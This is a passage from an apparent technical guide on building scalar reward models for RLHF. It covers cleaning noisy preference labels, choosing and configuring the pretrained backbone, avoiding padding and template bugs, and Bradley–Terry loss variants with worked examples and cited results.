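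It also can't show what data the backbone was pretrained on. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) addresses this with release dates. Its base models came out in January 2025, so it avoided older benchmarks such as the original RewardBench and used RewardBench 2, released in June 2025.

### Chat format and length

A chat model takes text in a fixed format, called a chat template, that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Each pair becomes two formatted texts with the same conversation but different final responses. The five pairs from the wedding record reuse four distinct texts. Policy training must later use the same template, or the reward model will receive input in an unfamiliar format.

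By default, TRL removes a pair if either text exceeds 1,024 tokens. This would hardly affect wedding notes but could remove much of a dataset of code or reports. The reward model would then be trained without long responses, which the policy may well produce. Truncating long responses is no safer, since the missing part may contain the mistake that decided the judgement. Liu and colleagues set a limit of 16,384 tokens, which covered most of their data. Before choosing a limit, the team should check how many pairs it would lose and what kind.

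### Wrong and disputed labels

Estimates of how many labels are wrong vary widely. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues used software that flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions. It flagged 6% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by language models, and 39% in HH-RLHF, the public release of Anthropic's comparisons. But in *PLC-DPO* (2026), a separate reward model disagreed with 22.9% of a sample of UltraFeedback's labels. The HH-RLHF figure could be too high because Pan and colleagues treat each response separately, so a good response that lost to a better one may look mislabelled.

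It is common to drop pairs on which annotators disagree. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends using three annotators per pair and discarding pairs with less than 70% agreement. Three people can only split 3–0 or 2–1, and 2–1 is 67%, so the rule removes every pair without a unanimous vote. If annotators each gave the majority answer 84% of the time, the rule would discard about 40% of the data and keep mostly easy pairs.

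A cheaper filter checks each label against a large language model's judgement. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) discards pairs when the two disagree, which left about 109,000 pairs. This removes mistakes, but also sincere judgements that differ from the model's. A team paying for human labels to learn how its users differ from existing models would be deleting the most useful labels.

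**Flipping labels.** In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried to find wrong labels in HH-RLHF without new annotation. They trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the difference across the ten models. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels.

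GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the labels in the 500 validation pairs with the highest averages, 54.4% where the average was near zero, and 16.4% in the 500 lowest. Reward models trained only on pairs from the bottom fifth did worse than guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next fifth did about as well as guessing. Reversing the labels in the bottom fifth turned those pairs into useful training data.

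Flipping a label only makes sense when it is more likely to be wrong than right. In the lowest group, flipping would raise agreement with GPT-4 from 16.4% to 83.6%, but near zero it would achieve nothing. Detection is also far from perfect. *PLC-DPO*, which corrects labels gradually while training a policy, was tested on data with 20% of the labels deliberately reversed. On average, it estimated the probability of reversal at 0.47 for those labels and 0.20 for the rest. Training for longer before making corrections raised the average score on three benchmarks from 71.0 to 73.6.

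A noisy validation set can hide the benefit of cleaning preference data. In Wang, Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the reward model trained on uncleaned data did better on the original validation labels, while the models trained on cleaned data were steadier and better overall on labels that GPT-4 had checked. Policies trained against the cleaned-data models were also more stable. GPT-4 judged these policies clearly less harmful and, by a smaller margin, more helpful. Since GPT-4 both checked the labels and judged the policies, these results partly measure agreement with GPT-4.

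**Soft labels.** Instead of picking a winner, the team can train on the share of annotators who preferred each response. If a share *c* preferred response A, the loss is

−*c* log σ(Δ) − (1 − *c*) log σ(−Δ),

which is lowest when Δ = log(*c*/(1 − *c*)). A 4–1 vote asks for a score difference of 1.39, and a 3–2 vote for only 0.41. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out a limitation. A Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the difference between scores, so two nearly identical responses look the same as two very different ones that divide opinion.

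Most of the team's pairs have a single judgement, so there is no share to use. Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 with a fixed value such as 0.9, which stops the model from becoming too confident. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found it useful for suspect pairs and for very easy ones, where the model otherwise learned superficial patterns. A uniform correction assumes every label is equally likely to be wrong, but Pan and colleagues argue that errors are more common on complex or ambiguous prompts. Their method leaves out a set fraction of the data during training, choosing examples whose labels conflict with those of similar texts.

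With only 17,500 judgements, one per pair, the team could score each pair with reward models that haven't trained on it, then ask a second person to judge the tenth of pairs whose labels look most doubtful. At the earlier estimate of three minutes per judgement and $16 an hour, that would cost about $1,400. The second judgements would also separate mistakes from differences in taste, which automatically flipping labels can't do.

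### How Skywork curated 26 million pairs

Skywork-Reward-V2 is the largest published attempt to clean preference data. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Language models wrote the prompts or responses in over 99% of the pairs.

The first stage covered fewer than a million pairs and ran for eight rounds. For each pair, language models noted the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, what the user probably wanted and how to judge the pair. Human annotators used these notes and external tools to label a "gold" set, and language models labelled a larger "silver" set.

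In each round, the researchers:

1. trained a reward model on the silver set and tested it on the gold set;
2. searched the unchecked pool for pairs resembling those the model had got wrong or was unsure about. A wrong prediction led to eight new pairs, while a correct one made with 60% confidence led to four;
3. had several language models label the new pairs, after showing them similar pairs that people had already labelled.

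When the researchers had language models relabel the gold set, the models matched 75% of the labels on objective questions and 63% on subjective ones. Adding human guidance and the similar examples from the last step raised these figures to 93% and 84%.

The second stage filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human annotators. The researchers trained another reward model, the gold model, on the human-verified labels alone. They kept a pair if the gold model agreed with its original label and either the best model from the first stage or the language-model judges did too. This left about 26 million pairs. As an experiment, they also reversed labels in the discarded pool and added those pairs back.

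People then checked samples of these decisions and agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones. When two older reward models did the filtering together, people agreed with 71% and 60%, respectively.

Fewer than 20 annotators worked on the project for about nine months, producing 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week at $0.10 to $0.70 each. That comes to roughly 100,000 labels, or less than 0.5% of the final dataset.

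### Quantity against curation

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of curation using an earlier version of the data, which had 16 million pairs. The table gives average benchmark scores as they added data from each round.

| Training data | Start | After 4 rounds | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models alone | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
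| The same, plus reversed pairs | 73.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Adding another 12 million uncurated pairs barely improved performance, whereas adding more curated pairs kept improving it. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on only about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the mixture, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

A separate comparison of public datasets supports the same conclusion. A reward model trained on all of them together averaged 68.9, while one trained only on HelpSteer3's roughly 40,000 human-labelled pairs averaged 68.2. A model trained on HelpSteer2, which has about 10,000 pairs, averaged 63.6, so size still matters even when annotation is careful.

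Benchmark scores probably overstate the benefit of this kind of curation. Annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and skipped those they couldn't decide, and Liu and colleagues observe that benchmark pairs also tend to have clear winners. They acknowledge that their protocol may miss minority preferences. A model trained this way could score very well on benchmarks and still judge matters of taste poorly.

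No one appears to have repeated these ablations directly. The closest evidence from 2026 is Wu, Zhang and colleagues' *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, which used 20,000 training pairs, the same number as the team's judgements. Its model, built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, averaged 77.6 on three benchmarks when it answered immediately and 84.3 when it could reason at length about uncertain cases. Skywork's model with the same backbone averaged 83.2. Wu and colleagues' model compares both responses at once, whereas Skywork's scores each separately. Still, the results suggest that millions of curated pairs help a model that must answer immediately, and that a model trained on far fewer can match it on these benchmarks by using more computation for each judgement.

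## Choosing the pretrained model and reading one score from it

Once the pairs are ready, the team needs a network that turns each formatted text into one number. In the standard design, this takes five steps:

1. The chat template joins the prompt and the response into one text.
2. The tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, converts the text into a list of token numbers.
3. The backbone processes the list and computes a hidden state at every token.
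4. The software keeps only the hidden state at the last real token, usually the marker that ends the response. Call this vector *h*.
5. The scalar head multiplies each number in *h* by a learned weight and adds up the results, usually with a constant: *r* = *w*·*h* + *b*.

If hidden states had three numbers instead of 4,096, then *h* = (2, −1, 0.5), *w* = (0.4, 0.3, −0.2) and *b* = 0 would give a reward of 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.4.

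The head has 4,096 weights and one constant, or about one in every two million of the model's parameters. The constant has no effect on pairwise training, since it is added to both scores and the loss depends only on their difference. The reward measures how far *h* lies along the direction of the vector *w*. Training therefore mostly changes the backbone so that better responses end up further along that direction.

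### Why the last token

The backbone processes tokens from left to right, so the hidden state at each token can reflect earlier tokens but not later ones, and only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole response. For example, if a note declining a wedding invitation ends by accepting it, the hidden states before that point can't reflect the mistake.

An alternative is to average the hidden states. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains that averaging preserves signals spread across the text but dilutes those found in only a few tokens. Averaging would therefore dilute the signal from one wrong number in a long answer.

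*Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) compared using the last token with averaging in a reward model that picked the best of several responses from Llama 2 7B. On one safety benchmark, a measure of unsafe responses fell from 35.2% to 17.7% with the last token but rose to 43.4% with averaging. The last token did better on seven of the eight measures.

The choice matters less in ordinary text classification. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) tested both on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and each scored higher on one dataset, by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. A special summary token at the start of the text performed very badly, as expected in a model whose first token can't attend to later ones. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), averaging detected sentiment slightly better in three models, but none of the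 differences were statistically significant.

Averaging clearly outperformed using the last token in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), which used hidden states to find the step at which an AI agent made its mistake. On one benchmark, averaging found the right step 39% of the time, compared with 29% for each step's last token. The paper suggests that the last token mostly reflects what comes next. This is probably less of a problem for a reward model, because training can teach the backbone to gather evidence about quality at the last token. Training can't do this if the backbone is frozen, so a team that freezes it should try both averaging and the last token.

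**A score at every token.** Lambert describes outcome reward models, which estimate at each token how likely a solution is to end in a correct answer. During training, every token in the solution gets the same label, correct or incorrect. Process reward models instead give a score at the end of each reasoning step. Frequent scores help policy training because, as Pan, Liang and Lin point out, a single reward at the end makes it hard to tell which parts of the response earned it.

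The team compares whole responses, so its data has no labels for individual tokens or steps. Developers can apply an ordinary scalar head to earlier tokens, but it was trained to give a score only at the last one. Even when trained on earlier tokens, a head on the top layer may be too limited to score them well. *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward* (2025) found that a small network on the top layer predicted token-level rewards less accurately than extra weights running through all the layers did.

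An encoder is a language model that reads in both directions, so every hidden state can reflect the whole text. *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) built reward models from encoders with as few as 400 million parameters. They were competitive with models more than 175 times larger on reasoning and safety comparisons, but no single model did well in every domain. An encoder could score responses for a narrow task with little compute, but it's a risky choice for a general-purpose assistant.

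In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) put the prompt and all the candidate responses into one text and read a score at the end of each response. With four responses, this cut the computation to about a quarter. Average accuracy across six image and video benchmarks was 64.8%, against 54.0% when the same backbone scored responses separately, but the gap was only 2 points with a different backbone. Each score can depend on earlier responses but not later ones, so they shuffled the order during training. This dependence on other candidates suits ranking but makes scores harder to compare between batches.

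### Padding, end tokens and templates

Software processes texts in batches, and fills out the shorter texts with padding tokens so that all the texts in a batch have the same length. It makes a mask with a 1 for each real token and a 0 for each padding token. Lambert's example code finds the position of the last real token by adding up the ones and subtracting 1, since positions start at zero.

This works only if the padding comes after the text. Many tokenisers put it first for text generation. In a batch 400 tokens wide, a text of 300 tokens would then start at position 100, but the code would read position 299, which is the text's 200th token. The code would read padding if the text were shorter than half the batch width.

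Faults like this rarely produce an error message, but they leave recognisable signs:

| Fault | What the head reads | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Padding on the wrong side | A token partway through the text, or padding | A response's score changes when longer texts join its batch |
| One token serves as both end marker and padding | The end of an earlier turn, if the software looks for the first padding token | The chosen and rejected responses get identical scores, and the loss stays at 0.693 |
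| Missing end token | The last word or punctuation mark | Cut-off responses get erratic scores, which change sharply when the end token is restored |
| Different chat template in policy training | A hidden state shaped by unfamiliar markers | Accuracy on held-out pairs falls when the policy-training code formats them |

The loss of 0.693 is log 2, which is the standard loss when both scores are equal. The second fault produces it because both texts in a pair share the same earlier turns, so the head receives the same hidden state for both.

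The team can catch most of these faults before training by printing the token at the position the head reads, scoring one response both alone and in a mixed batch, and comparing the token lists produced by the reward-training and policy-training code. Small rounding differences between scores are normal. Slightly rewording a response may also change its score, even if the code is correct. Pan, Liang and Lin describe this sensitivity to wording as a general weakness of reward models.

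Another fault is leaving the number of outputs at its default. Developers commonly build reward models with the sequence classification class in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which has two outputs by default. A scalar reward needs one, so the team should set the number explicitly. In a question on the Hugging Face forum, *Training RewardTrainer*, a user points out that an example based on GPT-2 left the default unchanged.

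### Which pretrained model to start from

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models trained from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. Each was trained on the same small set of human comparisons, with the learning rate tuned separately. Replacing the usual choice, a Llama 3 model, with the best model of similar size improved the RewardBench score by 3% to 14%. The strongest alternatives came from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families. All these models date from 2024, so the size of the improvement is more useful to a team today than the ranking.

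They also compared versions of Llama 3.1 8B at different stages of training. Tülu 3 is useful for this comparison because its developers released a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, after each stage.

| Starting model | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretraining only | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| Meta's Instruct version | 68.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
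| Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
| Tülu 3 after preference training | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| Tülu 3 after training on verifiable rewards | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 80.2 |

Instruction tuning improved scores substantially, mostly on safety and difficult chat. The raw model already scored 93.9 on easy chat, so it had little room to improve there. The later stages of Tülu 3's training made the model a slightly worse starting point. This is surprising for reasoning, since the last stage targeted mathematics. Ahrabian and colleagues note that most of the benchmark's reasoning questions test code, but they don't reach a conclusion about the cause.

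*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder benchmark, also found that skills from instruction tuning carry over to the reward model. In mathematics, reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct beat some built on Llama models with 70 billion parameters. A team training a reward model for a specialised assistant should therefore check how well each candidate backbone performs the assistant's task.

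**Same lineage as the policy.** Malik and colleagues also trained a policy with each of 17 reward models, starting from the Tülu 3 checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 raised the policy's average score on nine tasks from 54.1 to roughly 60. But the policy did much worse when the reward model came from a different lineage, even with some of the highest-scoring reward models. Training the reward model on different prompts from those used in policy training also hurt the policy's performance.

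Some of the mismatched reward models were built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, which comes from the same pretrained model as Tülu 3, so sharing a pretrained model wasn't enough. The result held when the researchers changed the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, but it comes from only one policy and a small number of reward models, and its cause is unclear. Lineage seems to matter much less when the reward model only picks the best of several finished responses. In a test of 113 reward models used this way, benchmark scores correlated closely with the quality of the chosen responses (0.87).

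A reward model and policy from the same lineage also use the same tokeniser, so the software can pass token lists between them. Malik and colleagues left out reward models with other tokenisers because supporting them was complicated.

**Size.** Larger backbones usually make better reward models, but the gains can be modest. Malik and colleagues' best released models scored 72.8 at 8 billion parameters and 76.1 at 70 billion. Skywork-Reward-V2, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on far more curated data, scored 84.1. Within the Skywork series, replacing a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 backbone with the 8-billion-parameter version raised the score from 75.5 to 78.4. An 8-billion-parameter Llama backbone did better than either, so changing the model family can matter more than doubling the size.

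These results favour starting the team's reward model from the checkpoint that will become the policy, taken after supervised fine-tuning and before any preference training. If another 8-billion-parameter model scores a few points higher on a benchmark, the team should test it in policy training before switching.

### Values inherited from pretraining

The choice of pretrained model also affects which values the reward model favours. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how each model scored many one-word answers. In earlier work with the same question, a Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest and a Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the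 same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

The pattern held across 54 versions of the question. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", relatively high, while Gemma-based models did the same for words about relationships, such as "friends". Psychologists call these two categories "agency" and "communion". The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the original language models gave these words, both before and after instruction tuning.

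Christian and colleagues tested whether preference data could remove the gap by training new reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. Roughly 100,000 comparisons were needed to largely remove it. A Qwen-based model favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma, and its gap with the other two remained after 100,000 comparisons.

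The team's 20,000 comparisons are well below that level, so the reward model will probably keep the backbone's values on questions that the labels rarely cover. The effect on a finished assistant is less certain, because the study scored mostly single words and didn't train policies against the reward models. All the new reward models also used LoRA, so full fine-tuning might remove the bias with less data. The team could run a similar test with little compute by building reward models from two backbones and looking for value-laden answers that they rank very differently.

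### How a new head can damage the backbone

The backbone's weights are pretrained, but the scalar head is new, so software usually fills *w* with small random numbers. Yang, Ma and colleagues, who use a two-layer head, draw its weights from a narrow normal distribution around zero and set its constants to zero. If the weights in *w* have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the numbers in *h* are typically about 1 in size, the first scores will have a standard deviation of 0.01 × √4,096, or 0.64. The two responses in a pair then start with similar scores, so the loss starts near 0.693. A much higher starting loss suggests that the initial weights are too large.

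Even with small weights, a random head can lead the backbone to distort useful features. The gradient of *r* with respect to *h* is *w*, so the first training steps push the hidden states of chosen responses along *w* and those of rejected responses the opposite way, while *w* is still an arbitrary direction. This distortion is most harmful on prompts unlike the training data. One precaution is to train the head alone briefly before training the backbone.

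Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, proposed another remedy. They kept the original language model head next to the scalar head and trained both on the same hidden states. The combined loss is

(1 − α) × preference loss + α × text-generation loss.

The text-generation loss falls as the language model head gives the chosen response a higher probability. Minimizing this loss encourages the backbone to keep the features it needs for writing text. The weight α is 0.001 for a single-layer scalar head and 0.01 for a two-layer one.

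The table shows accuracy for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. "Familiar" pairs come from the same collection as the training data. HHH-Alignment is a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

| Training pairs | Test | Frozen backbone | Ordinary fine-tuning | With text-generation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Familiar | 62.2 | 66.1 | 69.0 |
| 8,000 | HHH-Alignment | 68.8 | 65.1 | 71.9 |
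| 40,000 | Familiar | 63.9 | 68.8 | 71.5 |
| 40,000 | HHH-Alignment | 68.6 | 70.3 | 78.7 |
| 400,000 | Familiar | 63.8 | 72.1 | 73.2 |
| 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 66.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 |

With 8,000 pairs, ordinary fine-tuning did worse on HHH-Alignment than leaving the backbone frozen, as expected if distortion occurs. On a second unfamiliar test, MT-Bench, the two scored about the same (67.7 and 67.6), so the direct evidence for distortion is weak. There is better evidence that the remedy helps. With a single-layer head and 40,000 pairs, it raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's RewardBench score from 68.2 to 78.3. A two-layer head did about equally well there and worse in most of the other comparisons, so there is little reason to add the second layer.

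Yang, Ding and colleagues also ran an experiment with 20,000 comparisons, the same number as the team has, but the labels came from an existing reward model instead of people. This labelling model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on the full collection from which the comparisons were drawn. The researchers used the new reward models to pick the best of up to 405 responses, then scored the winners with the labelling model. Responses picked with the regularised 7-billion-parameter model scored about 1.5 points above the starting level, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary one. When the researchers trained policies with the reward models, true quality soon fell with the ordinary models but kept rising with the regularised ones. They had switched off the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so an ordinary reward model probably fails more slowly in practice than it did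 in these runs.

The basic idea was older. Lambert notes that OpenAI trained its 2021 models for checking maths solutions on text generation as well as correctness, and that later work mostly dropped the text-generation part. Yang, Ding and colleagues' version didn't become standard either. Malik and colleagues in 2025 and Christian and colleagues in 2026 both trained their models with the preference loss alone.

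Christian and colleagues also raise the possibility that the text-generation loss protects pretrained values along with pretrained features. They tested Llama and Gemma models that Yang, Ding and colleagues had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, and still found a large gap between agency and communion, though no one has isolated the loss's effect. With only 20,000 comparisons, the team has good reason to try the loss, but it should train a second model without it and compare the two models' accuracy on unfamiliar prompts and their rankings of value-laden answers.

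## Training the scalar head on pairs

During training, the network scores the chosen and rejected responses separately, and the loss compares the two scores.

### From choices to a loss

The Bradley–Terry model, published by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952, gives every item a positive strength *p*. Item A beats item B with probability *p*(A) / (*p*(A) + *p*(B)), so an item three times as strong as its opponent wins 75% of the time. A scalar head can return negative numbers, so developers treat its output *r* as the logarithm of the strength, which makes *p* = e^*r*. Write r_c for the chosen response's score and r_r for the rejected one's. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_c) gives

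P(chosen beats rejected) = e^(r_c) / (e^(r_c) + e^(r_r)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_c − r_r))) = σ(r_c − r_r).

Maximum likelihood means choosing the weights that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is the product of σ(r_c − r_r) over all the pairs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns a quantity to maximise into one to minimise. The loss for one pair is therefore

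−log σ(r_c − r_r).

Suppose the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.69, and the loss is 0.37.

A response in a preference dataset usually appears in only one comparison. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast this with a public chatbot ranking in which 130 language models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model's score rested on about 26,000 results. A reward model can learn from so little data per response because it doesn't estimate a separate score for each one. Since *r* = *w*·*h* + *b*, the difference between two scores is *w*·(h_c − h_r), and the head is doing logistic regression on the difference between two hidden states. What it learns from one pair carries over to other responses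 with similar hidden states.

### What each pair teaches

The gradient of the loss with respect to r_c is −(1 − σ(r_c − r_r)), and the gradient with respect to r_r is its negative. Each training step therefore pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down with equal force, which is the probability the model assigned to the rejected response being preferred.

| Chosen score minus rejected score | Probability of the annotator's choice | Loss | Push on each score |
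|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.98 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A pair that the model already ranks correctly by 4 points has about a fiftieth of the effect of one that it ranks incorrectly by 4 points. This concentrates training on the model's mistakes, but it also gives wrong labels a lot of influence. If an annotator clicks the wrong button on an obvious pair, the loss heavily penalizes the model for ranking that pair correctly.

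*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) points out that the gradient for the head's weights is the push on the scores multiplied by h_c − h_r, the difference between the two responses' hidden states. Two programs that differ by one wrong character may have almost the same hidden state, so the pair produces a weak update even when the model ranks it wrongly. Among the categories of RewardBench, reasoning pairs had the closest hidden states and the smallest gradients.

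Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the recent average distance between hidden states and divides it by that pair's own distance. With 80,000 training pairs, this raised reasoning accuracy from 75.4 to 80.7 for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 71.7 to 76.9 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Other categories changed little. The method assumes that pairs with close hidden states are hard but correctly labelled. In the team's data, annotators may have guessed on many of these pairs, and NormBT would give those guesses more weight.

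### Scores have no fixed zero

Any number added to both scores in a pair cancels out, just as the head's constant *b* does, even if that number varies by prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?* that if a reward *r*(*x*, *y*) for prompt *x* and response *y* fits the data, then *r*(*x*, *y*) + *C*(*x*) fits equally well for any function *C* of the prompt.

This is harmless when comparing responses to the same prompt. It doesn't change which policy is best either, because the policy can't choose its prompts. But if a poem scores 3 and a bug fix scores 1, the loss gives no reason to think the poem is the better response to its prompt.

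In practice, the same network scores every prompt, so its scores are often roughly comparable across prompts. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the average scores from Meta's reward models tracked people's quality ratings on a seven-point scale. For Llama 3, Meta used such scores to filter training examples, counting the top quarter as high quality. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) notes that these classifications often disagreed with ratings from a prompted Llama model. Meta kept examples that either method rated highly.

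Ouyang and colleagues fixed the overall zero point by shifting every score by one constant, so that the answers their labellers had written averaged zero. A single constant can't correct differences between prompts. Eisenstein and colleagues instead add a penalty to the loss during training:

η × (r_c + r_r)².

The penalty is zero when the two scores sum to zero. With η = 0.01, it adds 0.026 to the loss for scores of 1.2 and 0.4, 4.67 for scores of 11.2 and 10.4, and nothing for scores of 0.4 and −0.4. All three pairs have the same Bradley–Terry loss of 0.37, so the penalty determines which one training favours. TRL's documentation recommends η = 0.01, but the penalty is off by default.

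Eisenstein and colleagues needed the centring penalty because they were combining several reward models. Taking the lowest or median of five scores makes no sense if each model has its own zero point for the prompt. The penalty is also useful with a single model. A centred score is best read as how much better a response is than the typical training response to a similar prompt. A score of zero doesn't mean "acceptable", because two terrible answers to the same prompt will also be centred on zero.

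Another way to link the scales is to compare responses to different prompts. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, these comparisons produced better reward models than comparisons within a prompt, especially when the two responses to each prompt were similar in quality. But an existing reward model supplied all the labels, and people may find it much harder to compare responses to different prompts, such as a poem and a bug fix.

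### Margins, smoothing and whole rankings

The ordinary loss ignores how strongly an annotator preferred the chosen response. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) argues that this can lead to overfitting, particularly on noisy data. Llama 2's remedy was to subtract a margin *m* from the difference:

−log σ(r_c − r_r − *m*).

For scores of 1.2 and 0.4, a margin of 1 lowers the probability in the formula from 0.69 to 0.45 and raises the loss from 0.37 to 0.80. The size of the gradient on each score rises from 0.31 to 0.55, so training pushes the scores apart more strongly than it would with the ordinary loss.

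Meta tried two sets of margins. The small ones ran from 1 for "significantly better" down to 0 for "negligibly better", and the large ones from 3 to 0. The table shows accuracy on Meta's own helpfulness test set.

| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
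| Large | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

Adding the margin gained half a point, mostly on pairs that were already easy. It also pushed scores towards two extremes, and *Llama 2* warns that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 but still used the strength ratings to select data, training only on pairs rated "better" or "significantly better".

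Another approach multiplies each pair's loss by a weight that increases with the strength of the preference. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a scheme with weights of 1 for "slightly better", 3 for "better" and 10 for "much better". This gives strong preferences more influence without requiring a particular gap between the scores.

Label smoothing instead limits the gap between the chosen and rejected scores. With a target of 0.9 instead of 1, the push separating the scores becomes 0.9 − σ(r_c − r_r), which reaches zero when they differ by about 2.2. If the gap is larger, training pulls the scores back together.

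Xie and colleagues compared these variants on RewardBench, using the same 80,000 pairs and tuning the learning rate for each of the older methods.

| Loss | Gemma, 2 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 72.25 | 75.24 |
| Margin subtracted | 71.23 | 74.15 |
| Margin as a weight | 72.53 | 74.84 |
| Label smoothing | 69.95 | 74.39 |
| NormBT | 73.57 | 76.96 |

None of the three older variants beat the ordinary loss on both models. NormBT did, but by less than two points and in a test run by its inventors. Lambert also concludes that no standard practice has emerged from the many published modifications. A team with 20,000 comparisons should start with the ordinary loss and adopt a variant only if it does better on the held-out pairs.

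**Whole rankings.** When annotators rank several responses, the Plackett–Luce model gives a probability for the whole order. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best response from the full set, then the best of those remaining, and so on. If responses A, B and D score 2, 1 and 0, the probability of the order A, B, D is

e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) × e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49,

and the loss is −log 0.49, or 0.72. With only two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. Lambert notes that the early open models Starling 7B and 34B used this loss. It counts a ranking as one observation, so it avoids treating overlapping pairs as independent evidence, but its basic form has no place for ties. The team's data consists mostly of separate pairs, for which the two losses are identical.

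### Why one pass is usual

An epoch is one full pass through the training data. Lambert says the most common practice is to train reward models for one epoch, and Meta did so for Llama 2 after finding that longer training could lead to overfitting. TRL's documentation lists a default of three epochs, so the team would need to change that setting to train for one.

The loss encourages memorisation because it always falls further as the gap between the two scores grows. A network that sees the same pair again can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap, whether or not the label is right. Having only one judgement per pair makes this worse. If 84% of people would prefer response A, the ideal difference is 1.66, but with a single recorded vote for A, the loss keeps falling beyond that point. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), a longer version of Sun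 and colleagues' paper, cites a similar problem in direct preference optimisation, where the Bradley–Terry assumption can cause overfitting when the sampled preferences never vary.

During the first epoch, the model computes its loss on each batch before training on it, so the training loss is a fair estimate of performance on new pairs. From the second epoch on, the training loss partly measures memorization. The usual sign of overfitting is a sudden drop in training loss at the start of an epoch while the loss on held-out pairs rises.

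The earlier estimate of annotator error gives another check. If every annotator gives the majority answer 84% of the time, even a perfect model can't get its average loss below 0.44 on new judgements. A training loss far below that suggests the model is memorising individual labels.

A reward model can become overconfident without any change in its accuracy. Suppose a model ranks 75% of held-out pairs correctly, with a gap of 1 point on every pair and an average loss of 0.56. If further training triples every gap without changing any ranking, accuracy stays at 75% but the loss rises to 0.80, because the model is now much more confident in its wrong rankings. It therefore helps to track accuracy, loss and the average gap between scores on the held-out pairs.

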